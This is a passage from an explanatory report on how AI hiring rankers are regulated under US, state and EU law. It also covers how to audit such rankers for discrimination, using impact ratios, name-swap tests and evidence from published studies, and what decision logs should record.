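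Diallo would probably lose under this reading. A preference for recent experience is rational, and an employer that doesn't know how its ranker treats career gaps is unlikely to be suspected of intentional discrimination. The reading would also leave little protection against bias that a model has picked up without anyone intending it, which is the most likely kind. She could still argue that an unexplained score is arbitrary, since the Office's examples are familiar tests and checks whose purpose an employer can state.

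### The reply of former officials

On 1 July 2026, a group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a summary of the dispute by the law firm Husch Blackwell, sets out their arguments. The former officials point out that Title VII has always covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, and that the Supreme Court has applied it to unintentional discrimination for decades. They object that the Office relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and gives no evidence that the established reading makes employers base decisions on race. They also warn that the opinion would let employers use AI screening tools without checking them against job requirements.

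Burrows argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the question under Title VII for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer that can't explain why its software rejects people will find that question hard to answer.

The former officials have the stronger reading of existing law. The Office suggests that *Griggs* was really about suspected intent, noting that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts may well have influenced the justices, but the Court's stated reason was that a lack of intent didn't excuse the company. The Office's account of alternatives has a similar weakness, because Congress tied that part of the test to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, and the Office relies partly on *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, which the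 Supreme Court decided the next day.

The Office's prediction about where the law may go has stronger support. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims but warned that without safeguards they could lead to racial quotas. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it limited a similar provision of the Voting Rights Act to cases that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The former officials reply that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts, which is quite different from hiring. A court could still extend its reasoning to hiring.

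### What remains in force

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts. As Husch Blackwell points out, it can't amend Title VII or overrule the Supreme Court, and private claimants and state agencies can still bring cases. A worker must normally file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but she can still sue if the agency takes no action. The opinion expressly excludes age discrimination, which has its own statute and is central to *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending suit over AI screening.

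In July 2026 the EEOC announced plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines through two separate rules, one for the interpretive parts and one for record-keeping, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026). By late October it had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, the last step reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The existing rules apply until the EEOC completes the process. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related.

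Rescission would remove the most detailed federal account of how to pass the three-step test, although the test itself would remain in the statute. This could hurt careful employers as well as claimants, since a company that has validated its ranker would no longer have an official standard to cite. Guidance on particular practices is disappearing too. On 28 October 2026, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records in hiring.

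The change has gone further in criminal justice. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids police departments and courts that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) barred private claimants from suing for disparate impact under Title VI, so they depended on federal agencies to act. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules (National Law Review, *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations*, 2025). A person who suspects that software describes Black suspects more harshly in police reports therefore has fewer federal options than a rejected job applicant.

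### California and Illinois

State law matters more as federal enforcement weakens. California's Civil Rights Council, which writes rules under the state's employment discrimination statute, adopted regulations on automated decision systems that took effect on 1 October 2025. They cover software that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so Diallo's ranker wouldn't be exempt just because a recruiter makes the final decision. An employer may not use a system that discriminates on a protected ground, whether through disparate treatment or disparate impact. The regulations also address proxies, characteristics closely correlated with a protected one.

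California gives employers a strong reason to test their hiring systems for bias, though it doesn't require them to. A court or agency considering a claim or defence may look at whether the employer tested the system, how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. An employer that didn't test has no such evidence to offer, and ignoring a problem that testing found creates evidence against the employer. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. A vendor that screens applicants on an employer's behalf can count as the employer's agent, which makes it harder for each company to blame the other.

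From 1 January 2027, separate California privacy regulations will require larger businesses that let automated technology replace or substantially replace human judgement in hiring to notify applicants beforehand and, in some cases, let them opt out. Under the discrimination rules, people can already complain to a state agency. In October 2026, the ACLU (2026), a US civil liberties group, asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation over Emotify, a test that asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that the test resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people, though the department would have to establish whether it does.

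Illinois took a simpler approach with HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act from 1 January 2026. Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating on a protected ground in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Because the law covers effects, Diallo wouldn't have to show that anyone intended to discriminate. Employers must also give notice that they are using AI for these purposes. The statute covers recruitment but requires notice to "employees", so the details, which it leaves to the Illinois Department of Human Rights, matter for applicants.

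### Why complying with the AI Act doesn't settle the matter

The EU AI Act treats bias as a product defect. Article 10 requires a provider to look for bias in its data and reduce it, and the provider can meet this duty by doing competent work before it sells the system. Equality law, by contrast, concerns what happened to people when an employer used the system.

Suppose Diallo's vendor tests its ranker on thousands of synthetic resumes, finds similar average scores for women and men, and documents everything properly. The haulage company then sets a cutoff of 70. Many women returning to work after caring for children apply, and most score just below it. The vendor may have complied fully with Article 10, but the company must still justify a practice that disadvantages women. Neither the product's CE mark nor a presumption of conformity is a defence, because the presumption covers only the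 AI Act's own requirements. The Act's recitals also state that classifying a system as high-risk doesn't make its use lawful under other legislation.

A market surveillance authority can fine the vendor or order it to fix the product, but Diallo would seek compensation from the employer under the national law that implements the directives. The directives also already applied when the company rejected her, whereas the high-risk duties may not apply to the ranker for years.

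The AI Act could still help her prove a claim, because the logs and test results a vendor keeps to comply with it could supply the facts a court needs to presume discrimination. An employer could also use these records in its defence if they showed that the score predicts good work and that milder settings performed worse. But a breach of the Act wouldn't prove discrimination by itself, because a vendor with incomplete paperwork can still sell a ranker that treats people fairly.

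### Testing for group differences and acting on the result

To tell whether its ranker disadvantages women or Black applicants, an employer needs to know, or at least estimate, applicants' sex and race. In the US, the legal basis for collecting this information is weakening. Seyfarth explains that employers' grounds for asking applicants and staff about race and sex have come from the Guidelines' record-keeping rules together with the EEOC's annual workforce reports. The reports date from 1966 and covered private companies with at least 100 employees. On 8 December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to end them, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026).

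The record-keeping rules for applicants are a separate obligation. In June 2026, two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, the White House office that reviews regulations extended its approval of these rules to June 2029, according to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026). The extension won't keep the rules in force if the EEOC completes its rescission.

The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued before an earlier vote in July that the data collection itself "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination", as Olson and Savage (2026) reported in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replied that ending it would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. Without a table of hiring rates by race, nobody can detect a ranker that marks down one group, including white or male applicants,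 whom Title VII protects equally. Lucas has a point, though, that employers with such a table may feel pressure to even out the rates. While the EEOC has moved to end its collection, the EU amended the AI Act in 2026 to let more companies process sensitive data to find and correct bias.

Correcting a disparity can itself create legal risk. If the vendor found that its ranker scored women lower, the crudest fix would be to add points to their scores or give them a lower cutoff. Title VII has expressly forbidden both for employment tests since 1991. EU law allows employers some positive action, but the Court of Justice has rejected automatic preferences that prevent candidates from being assessed individually.

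A subtler fix is to stop penalising anyone for career gaps. Under EU law this is an ordinary way to avoid indirect discrimination. In the US, the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and it applies similar logic to sex. The Supreme Court may soon address the issue. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a case about selective middle schools in Maryland that the Court agreed to hear in October 2026. Parents claim that the school district designed a race-neutral policy to admit fewer Asian American children. The lower courts dismissed the case because those children's share of places still exceeded their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether the parents must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

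The case concerns public schools and the Constitution, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that it could affect employment. If the parents win, a man rejected after a vendor rewrote its prompt might find it easier to sue, even if the new prompt still selected men at a higher rate than women.

In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding exam results after candidates had studied for the exam and taken it, but said that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A vendor is therefore safer if it tests and corrects its ranker before an employer opens a vacancy than if it rescores people who have already applied. It is safer still if it can record a job-related reason for the change. Diallo's vendor would have such a reason, since the advertisement never asked for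 recent experience.

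## How to measure whether a model treats groups differently

The two main ways to look for group differences are to compare outcomes for real applicants from each group and to run a name-swap test, in which copies of one file differ only in the name. A system can pass either test and fail the other, so it matters which one a vendor ran.

### Selection rates, impact ratios and chance

A comparison of real applicants begins with each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance. Dividing that rate by the rate of the group selected most often gives the impact ratio:

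Selection rate = applicants in the group who advance ÷ all applicants in the group

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women advance to an interview. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, and an employer with these results should look into the cause. Researchers and vendors still use the rule despite the EEOC's plan to rescind it.

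The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, and with few applicants a low ratio may be bad luck. A two-proportion test checks for this. The tester calculates p, the selection rate for both groups together, and then z, which compares the gap between the groups with the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. In the example, p is 140 ÷ 400 = 0.35, and z is 0.10 ÷ 0.048, or about 2.1. By convention, a z of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant, because a gap that large in either direction would occur only about 5% of the time if men and women had the same chance of advancing.

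With a tenth as many applicants, 8 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women advance. The impact ratio is still 0.75, but z falls to about 0.66, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. In a very large sample, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If 40% of 10,000 men and 38% of 10,000 women advance, the impact ratio is 0.95, but z is about 2.9, so the gap is almost certainly real. It therefore makes sense to report both the impact ratio and z.

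In Amina Diallo's case, 38 of 212 applicants scored 70 or more. Suppose that half of the 212 were women, and that 22 men and 16 women made the cutoff. The impact ratio would be 0.73, well under four-fifths, but z would be only about 1.1. A single vacancy, even one with 200 applicants, often provides too little data to tell whether such a gap is due to chance.

### How pooling hides differences

Diallo's lawyers might therefore ask for the results of every vacancy that used the same ranker. Pooling vacancies gives larger numbers, but it can make real differences disappear:

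| | Group A advances | Group B advances | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Job 2 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule badly, with a z of about 3.1, but the pooled ratio is exactly 1. Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose one employer advances half of its applicants from every group and another advances a tenth. If 150 of 200 people in group A apply to the first employer, but only 50 of 200 in group B do, and the rest apply to the second, the overall rates are 40% for A and 20% for B, even though each employer advanced both groups at the same rate.

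*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) showed that pooling hides differences in real hiring data. The study, by a team based largely at Stanford University, covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics, which had applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish between at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role and random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

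Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, so the vendor passes comfortably. The researchers then examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96, and they corrected for false alarms because hundreds of tests will produce some failures by chance.

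Among positions with enough data, the models' recommendations had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed.

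In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana compares the pattern to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The actual pattern was more lopsided, because only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on White applicants. The many positions with small gaps seem to have mostly hidden those with large ones. The vendor did try to remove bias from each model before use, and its own researchers had published pooled results with no ratio below 0.8.

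These figures don't transfer directly to language models, which read resumes instead of scoring games. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, and the researchers couldn't tell who would have done the job well or whom the employers hired. But the arithmetic of pooling applies to any vendor with many customers, and an example in the official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to merge data from several employers.

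Impact ratios also can't detect whether the same people are being rejected everywhere. In the same data, 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 of its past applicants on 495 models, and all of them would have passed at least 52, but people apply to a limited range of jobs. In a simulation of fairly broad job searches, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues warn that products from different companies can also reject the same people if they share a base model, and many hiring products rent theirs from the same few developers.

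### How a name-swap test works

A low impact ratio might mean that the ranker penalises women, or that the women who applied for that job had less bookkeeping experience. A name-swap test separates these explanations by holding experience constant, so any consistent difference in the results must come from the names.

Economists developed the method to study human recruiters, by sending employers fictitious resumes. In the best-known version, from 2004, resumes with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with typically Black names. In a much larger experiment published in 2022, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big American companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points among applications to the same company.

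In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated that larger experiment with 14 language models in place of the recruiters. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to inviting the applicant to a phone interview.

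Pairs in which both profiles get the same answer reveal nothing about bias, so the analysis uses only the pairs that split. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named profile got a "yes", and c the number in which only the Black-named profile did. If names made no difference, b and c would be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far apart they are:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

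For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443 out of 24,024 pairs. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. The test gives a χ² of about 186, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. The name changed the answer in fewer than 6% of pairs, so a tester who tries a few dozen resumes will probably not detect the gap.

### What the main experiments found

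Gao and colleagues found no significant preference for White names in the other 13 models, all released in 2024 or later. Nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The results for sex followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for sex differences favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

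Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, used real resumes and interview transcripts from 801 applicants for teaching jobs at a large Texas school district. They made eight versions of each file to cover four racial groups and two sexes. Models then summarized each candidate and rated them from 1 to 5. Across the eleven models in the final study, women and non-White candidates scored slightly higher than men and White candidates. The researchers translate these gaps into differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates, with the largest at the strictest cutoff.

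They also calculated impact ratios for the real applicants, which depended heavily on the rating cutoff. With GPT-3.5, Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating of 5 more often than White applicants. When the researchers lowered the cutoff to 4, White applicants advanced more often, and at 3 the groups were nearly equal. The estimates are imprecise, but an employer could clearly change which group appears disadvantaged by moving the cutoff.

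The largest of these experiments combined race and sex. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented resumes from 0 to 100. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five gave women higher scores than men and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. With GPT-3.5, Black women averaged 0.38 points above White men, White women 0.22 above and Black men 0.30 below. Averaged over both sexes, Black candidates scored only 0.07 points below White candidates, so a test of race alone would have missed most of these differences, just as pooling two jobs hides the gap in each.

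An and colleagues found that the model mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of a third of a point out of 100 means that a few people scored five points lower. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely than White men to advance, and Black women were 1.7 points more likely.

None of these name effects would come close to failing the four-fifths rule. A gap of 1.4 points at a selection rate of 35% gives an impact ratio of about 0.96. But the rule screens for disparate impact, and rejecting someone because of her name is disparate treatment, for which the law has no 20% allowance. At a vendor that processes a million applications a year, a two-point gap could change the result for thousands of people.

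### Why the results conflict

GPT-3.5 is now mainly of historical interest, but it is useful here because all three experiments tested it and got different results.

| Experiment | What the model read | Form of answer | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real resumes and interview transcripts | Summary, then ratings from 1 to 5 | Favoured women | Favoured non-White candidates |
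| An and colleagues | Invented resumes | Score from 0 to 100 | Favoured women | Marked down Black men, but not Black women |
| Gao and colleagues | Short profiles and basic job details | Yes or no | Favoured men | Favoured White candidates |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training to remove bias first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. They gave every model the same prompt, so they have good evidence that the model version matters. But their account of the earlier period rests on a single model, GPT-3.5, which showed the opposite bias in another team's set-up. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which may explain part of the disagreement.

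The task can matter as much as the model version. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people, for example on negotiating to buy a car. Across 42 prompt templates, the models gave worse advice for names associated with women and racial minorities, and the worst for Black women's names. Gaebler and colleagues tested models including GPT-4 on applications for teaching jobs, and the models leaned slightly towards women and minorities. An employer therefore can't infer how a model ranks resumes from how it behaves in another task.

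The answer format also affects what a test can detect. A score can show a slight preference, whereas a yes-or-no answer changes only when the name decides a borderline case. Wording matters too, though not always much. When Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt four times, left out the interviews, or replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, the sizes of the gaps changed but the general pattern held.

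When a prompt asks a model to choose between candidates, their order affects the choice. *Fragile preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2026) tested three models on resumes of similar quality for four professions. The models tended to choose the first candidate when both were strong and the second when both were weaker. These order effects were mostly larger than any effect of gender. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, also found that candidate order and demographic cues can affect a model's choice.

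Order effects can also conceal a preference. Suppose a model slightly prefers men's names but more strongly prefers whoever comes first. At temperature zero, it always picks the first candidate, so a tester who tries both orders records a tie. Yin and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison many times at a higher temperature, with each order used equally often. If the man then wins clearly more than half the time, the model has a preference that the tie concealed. Yin and colleagues also found that models favoured certain individual names for reasons unrelated to race or sex, so a test with one name per group could mistake a preference for "Emily" for a preference for women. Gaebler and colleagues used twenty names per group and found that individual names made little difference.

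A published result about a model is weak evidence about a vendor's product built on it. The vendor has to test the configured system, with its own prompt and answer format, and repeat the test when the model changes.

### What a name-swap test misses

Changing the name on Diallo's resume to Emily Clarke would leave other proxies for her sex and origin, such as the career gap and the voluntary work for a Senegalese women's association. A ranker that ignores names but penalizes career gaps would pass a name-swap test no matter how many women it put in the "not recommended" folder.

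Careful testers tend to make this problem worse by removing details that would contradict the new name. Gaebler and colleagues deleted references to husbands, wives, children and ethnic background, and replaced each applicant's university with one of three large ones in Texas. These changes kept mixed signals from confusing the comparison, but they also mean the test provides little evidence of how a model treats a historically Black college or a women's college.

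The same researchers removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the files and trained a simple statistical model to guess each applicant's race and sex from the rest. Its guesses were almost as accurate as with the full files. Impact ratios also changed little when GPT-3.5 rated the redacted applications.

A tester can extend the method by swapping other details one at a time, such as the association or the gap. Swapping the association is straightforward because an accounts assistant's suitability doesn't depend on which charity she kept the books for. The gap is harder to interpret. If closing it raises Diallo's score, then gaps affect the ranker's scores, but the employer would need evidence about the job to establish whether they should.

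Name-swap tests also can't predict how many women in a real applicant pool will score below a cutoff of 70, because they give every group the same qualifications. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) tested real applicants instead in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*. They work for Eightfold, which sells its own hiring model, and they used about 10,000 of its candidate-job pairs. Even with names removed, the lowest racial impact ratios for the nine language models they tested ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, and only one was above 0.8. Eightfold's own model scored 0.96.

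These ratios don't prove that the language models were unfair, though they look alarming. Each divides the worst result among seven racial groups by the best, so one group's low result can lower it. For GPT-4o, the worst result was for Native American applicants, while the ratio for Black applicants was 0.86. Some of the gaps may reflect differences in applicants' relevant experience. The researchers also had a strong commercial interest in the outcome.

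The Eightfold study tests whether the score predicts anything, which a name-swap test does not. A ranker that gave out random scores would treat all names alike but be useless. Anzenberg and colleagues measured how often each model scored a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one. The language models did so 74% to 77% of the time and Eightfold's model 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the study counted candidates as successful if they got an interview, an offer or the job, not if they did the job well. If recruiters saw Eightfold's score when they made those decisions, the comparison would also favour Eightfold's model.

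### Passing the test and still discriminating

A vendor can choose among many prompts, cutoffs, answer formats and comparisons, so it can find a test that its product passes, perhaps without meaning to. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) calls this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, a term from earlier work. The paper's four case studies demonstrate that such failures can happen, but they don't measure how common they are.

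In the case closest to hiring, a model performed equally well for every group by a standard measure of quality, but its use led to the selection of fewer Black and Hispanic candidates than White ones. The same could happen with a resume summariser. Its summaries could all be accurate but mention leadership more often for men and reliability more often for women. Recruiters who want leaders would then choose more men. A tester who graded only accuracy would miss this difference in who gets interviewed, which is what matters under the law.

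In the other three cases, the testing does not match how the model is used. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, gives results that vary with the technique, so an unfair model may pass if the tester chooses a mild one. A model that behaves well when asked a single question may behave differently in a long conversation, which is how a recruiter would use a chatbot. Customers can also change settings such as temperature after the vendor has finished testing.

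In Roy and colleagues' experiment, one model shortlisted every software engineering resume when asked for a yes or no. A vendor that tested this prompt would report an impact ratio of 1, because a system that selects everyone can't select one group more than another. If the employer then used the same model's scores with a cutoff of 70, that ratio would not apply.

The best protection is to choose the test before seeing any results, and to measure whatever decides who advances. For Diallo's ranker, this means taking scores from the live prompt, applying the employer's cutoff of 70, and breaking the results down by vacancy. Reoffending scores also need other comparisons, particularly of error rates, because someone wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend can lose their liberty.

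### Where the group labels come from

A name-swap test can be run without information about real people's race or sex, because the tester invents the names. Calculating impact ratios requires that information, and each way of getting it introduces errors.

The simplest way to learn applicants' race and sex is to ask them. Self-reported data are usually the most accurate, but many applicants aren't asked or don't answer. In the pymetrics data, each employer decided whether the vendor could ask, and about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues also excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who stated their race, and think they undercounted adverse impact as a result. Researchers can also assign the labels themselves, as Gaebler and colleagues did by watching the interview videos. A second person checked a sample of 50 and agreed with the original labels on sex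 98% of the time and on race 90% of the time.

Testers can also infer groups from names, using records such as voter files. This works for existing data, but wrong guesses make groups look more alike than they are. In the earlier example, 40% of men and 30% of women advance. If one person in five in each group is mislabeled, the measured rates become 38% and 32%. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so a system that failed the four-fifths rule now passes.

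In the EU, the GDPR gives special protection to some of these labels, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The haulage company could therefore compare its ranker's scores for women and men under the ordinary data protection rules. To compare ethnic groups, it would need a specific legal basis, which the new Article 4a of the AI Act can provide. Guessing ethnicity from surnames doesn't remove this requirement. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about publishing the names of people's partners, the EU's Court of Justice held that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait get the same protection.

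Article 4a applies only where synthetic data wouldn't be enough, so a company should start with name-swap tests on invented resumes. It would have a good argument for relying on Article 4a if it wanted to know how the ranker affects its actual applicants, which synthetic data can't show.

Because the article's safeguards bar the company from sharing the sensitive data, it may have to match ethnicity to scores itself instead of sending a list to the vendor. The company must also delete the data afterwards, which could leave a regulator unable to repeat the calculation two years later. A careful company would therefore keep the totals, such as 60 of 200, along with the cutoff, the prompt and the model version. These records are enough to recalculate the impact ratio and z, and they don't identify anyone if the groups are large enough.

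## Records from which a decision can be reconstructed

Totals from a company's bias tests can show how its ranker treated groups, but not why the ranker rejected one applicant. To find that out, an investigator needs a record of the individual decision and of the system as it was that day. The EU AI Act requires both automatic logs and technical documentation.

### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The provider's instructions must explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. A regulator can demand access to any logs the provider controls.

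The Act sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who checked the result. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, contains no such list for hiring. Amina Diallo's vendor must therefore decide what its ranker should log. The vendor might record only error messages and the time of each run, and argue that this is enough to monitor the product.

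A better starting point is an inference log, which gets a new entry each time the model processes an input. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* links such logs to all three purposes in Article 12.

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, any pre-trained models from other companies and how the provider used them, the main design choices and assumptions, and the changes made over the system's life. The provider must also include dated and signed test reports, with the metrics it used for accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

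The documentation describes how the ranker was supposed to work, while the log records what it did with a particular resume. For example, the documentation may show that the vendor tested version 14 of its prompt, but only the log can show whether version 14 produced Diallo's score.

### What the draft standards add

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, for a vote in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). In the draft, a log entry can include the time, the component or person it came from, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Errors, unusual inputs and human interventions can trigger an entry, as can signs of bias or drift that monitoring software detects.

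Under the draft, organisations must choose which events to log according to risk, and explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. They must also justify any limits they place on logging for privacy reasons and specify what happens if the log runs out of space. This would help an auditor, because a vendor that left recruiters' actions out of the log would have to give its reasons in writing.

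CEN's European draft, *prEN 18229-1*, builds on the international one. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification, while the European one connects it to the AI Act and so can create a presumption of conformity. By June 2026, the international text had reached its final draft and the European text had gone out for comment. European publication is planned for May and June 2027, which would leave vendors about six months before the high-risk duties begin.

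The European draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Diallo needs more than that, because a regulator could confirm that the approved ranker was scoring job applicants as intended even if nobody could find out why she got 64.

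The draft sets stricter requirements where the possible harm is worse. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. Missing out on a job is arguably irreversible, because someone else will be doing the job by the time Diallo learns what happened, though vendors may deny this.

### How long companies must keep the records

| Rule | What to keep | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
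|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Records that demonstrate compliance | Developer | Three years after creating the record |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Records that demonstrate compliance | Deployer | Three years after the decision |
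| California, employment regulations | Data from automated decision systems | Employer, including agents that screen for it | Four years |

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs can be far too short. In France, a person can sue for employment discrimination up to five years after it comes to light, so the logs might be deleted years before the deadline. In Germany, a rejected applicant generally has only two months to claim compensation from the employer, so the logs would still exist. The Act also requires the retention period to suit the system's intended purpose, so a vendor with French customers would struggle to defend keeping logs for only six months.

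California's rule is the most useful to an applicant. It covers data about individual applicants as well as decisions and outcomes, according to Proskauer's *California's New AI Employment Regulations Are Set to Go Into Effect* (2025), so it would include Diallo's resume, score and rejection.

Colorado requires employers to keep compliance records for three years, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The law is mainly about notice and human review, and an employer might be able to show that it gave notice without keeping the ranker's prompt or scores. In that case, a regulator couldn't use the records to compare how the ranker treated women and men.

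Colorado's retention periods start at different times for vendors and employers, which can also leave a gap. Suppose a vendor documents its prompt in January 2027 and an employer uses that prompt to reject someone in December 2029. The vendor may delete its record a month later, but the employer must keep its own until December 2032. For almost three years, the employer could have a record of the decision that nobody can interpret because the vendor's record is gone.

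### The log entry for Diallo's application

A useful entry answers the questions that an investigator would ask about the decision:

| Field | Diallo's entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input version | Her PDF and the text extracted from it | What did the model read about her? |
| Model version | The exact version, not just the product name | Which model produced the score? |
| Prompt version | Template 14, with the employer's requirements and weights as of that day | What did the vendor and employer ask the model to do? |
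| Retrieved documents | None | Did the model see anything else? |
| Settings | Temperature zero, one run | How might chance have affected the score? |
| Raw output | The full text, including 64 and "limited recent experience" | What did the model return before other software processed it? |
| Guardrail verdicts | Output filter: nothing withheld | Did a guardrail change or block anything? |
| Decision rule | Cutoff of 70; placed in "not recommended" | How did the score become a recommendation? |
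| Recruiter's action | Resume not opened; rejected with the rest of the folder, with name and time | Did a person consider her application? |
| Authorised exception | None | Did anyone depart from the usual rules, and who allowed it? |

The entry includes both the PDF and the extracted text because software can misread a resume. If Diallo's resume had used two columns, the software might have dropped her most recent job. The model's output would then have been accurate for the text it received, but an investigator with only the PDF would attribute the error to the model.

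Some systems retrieve documents before scoring an applicant, such as profiles of the employer's best bookkeepers. These profiles change as people join and leave, so the log needs to include the versions the model was given. The counter-bias instruction is a line in the prompt and produces no separate result. The log can therefore show that the prompt included the instruction, but not whether the model followed it.

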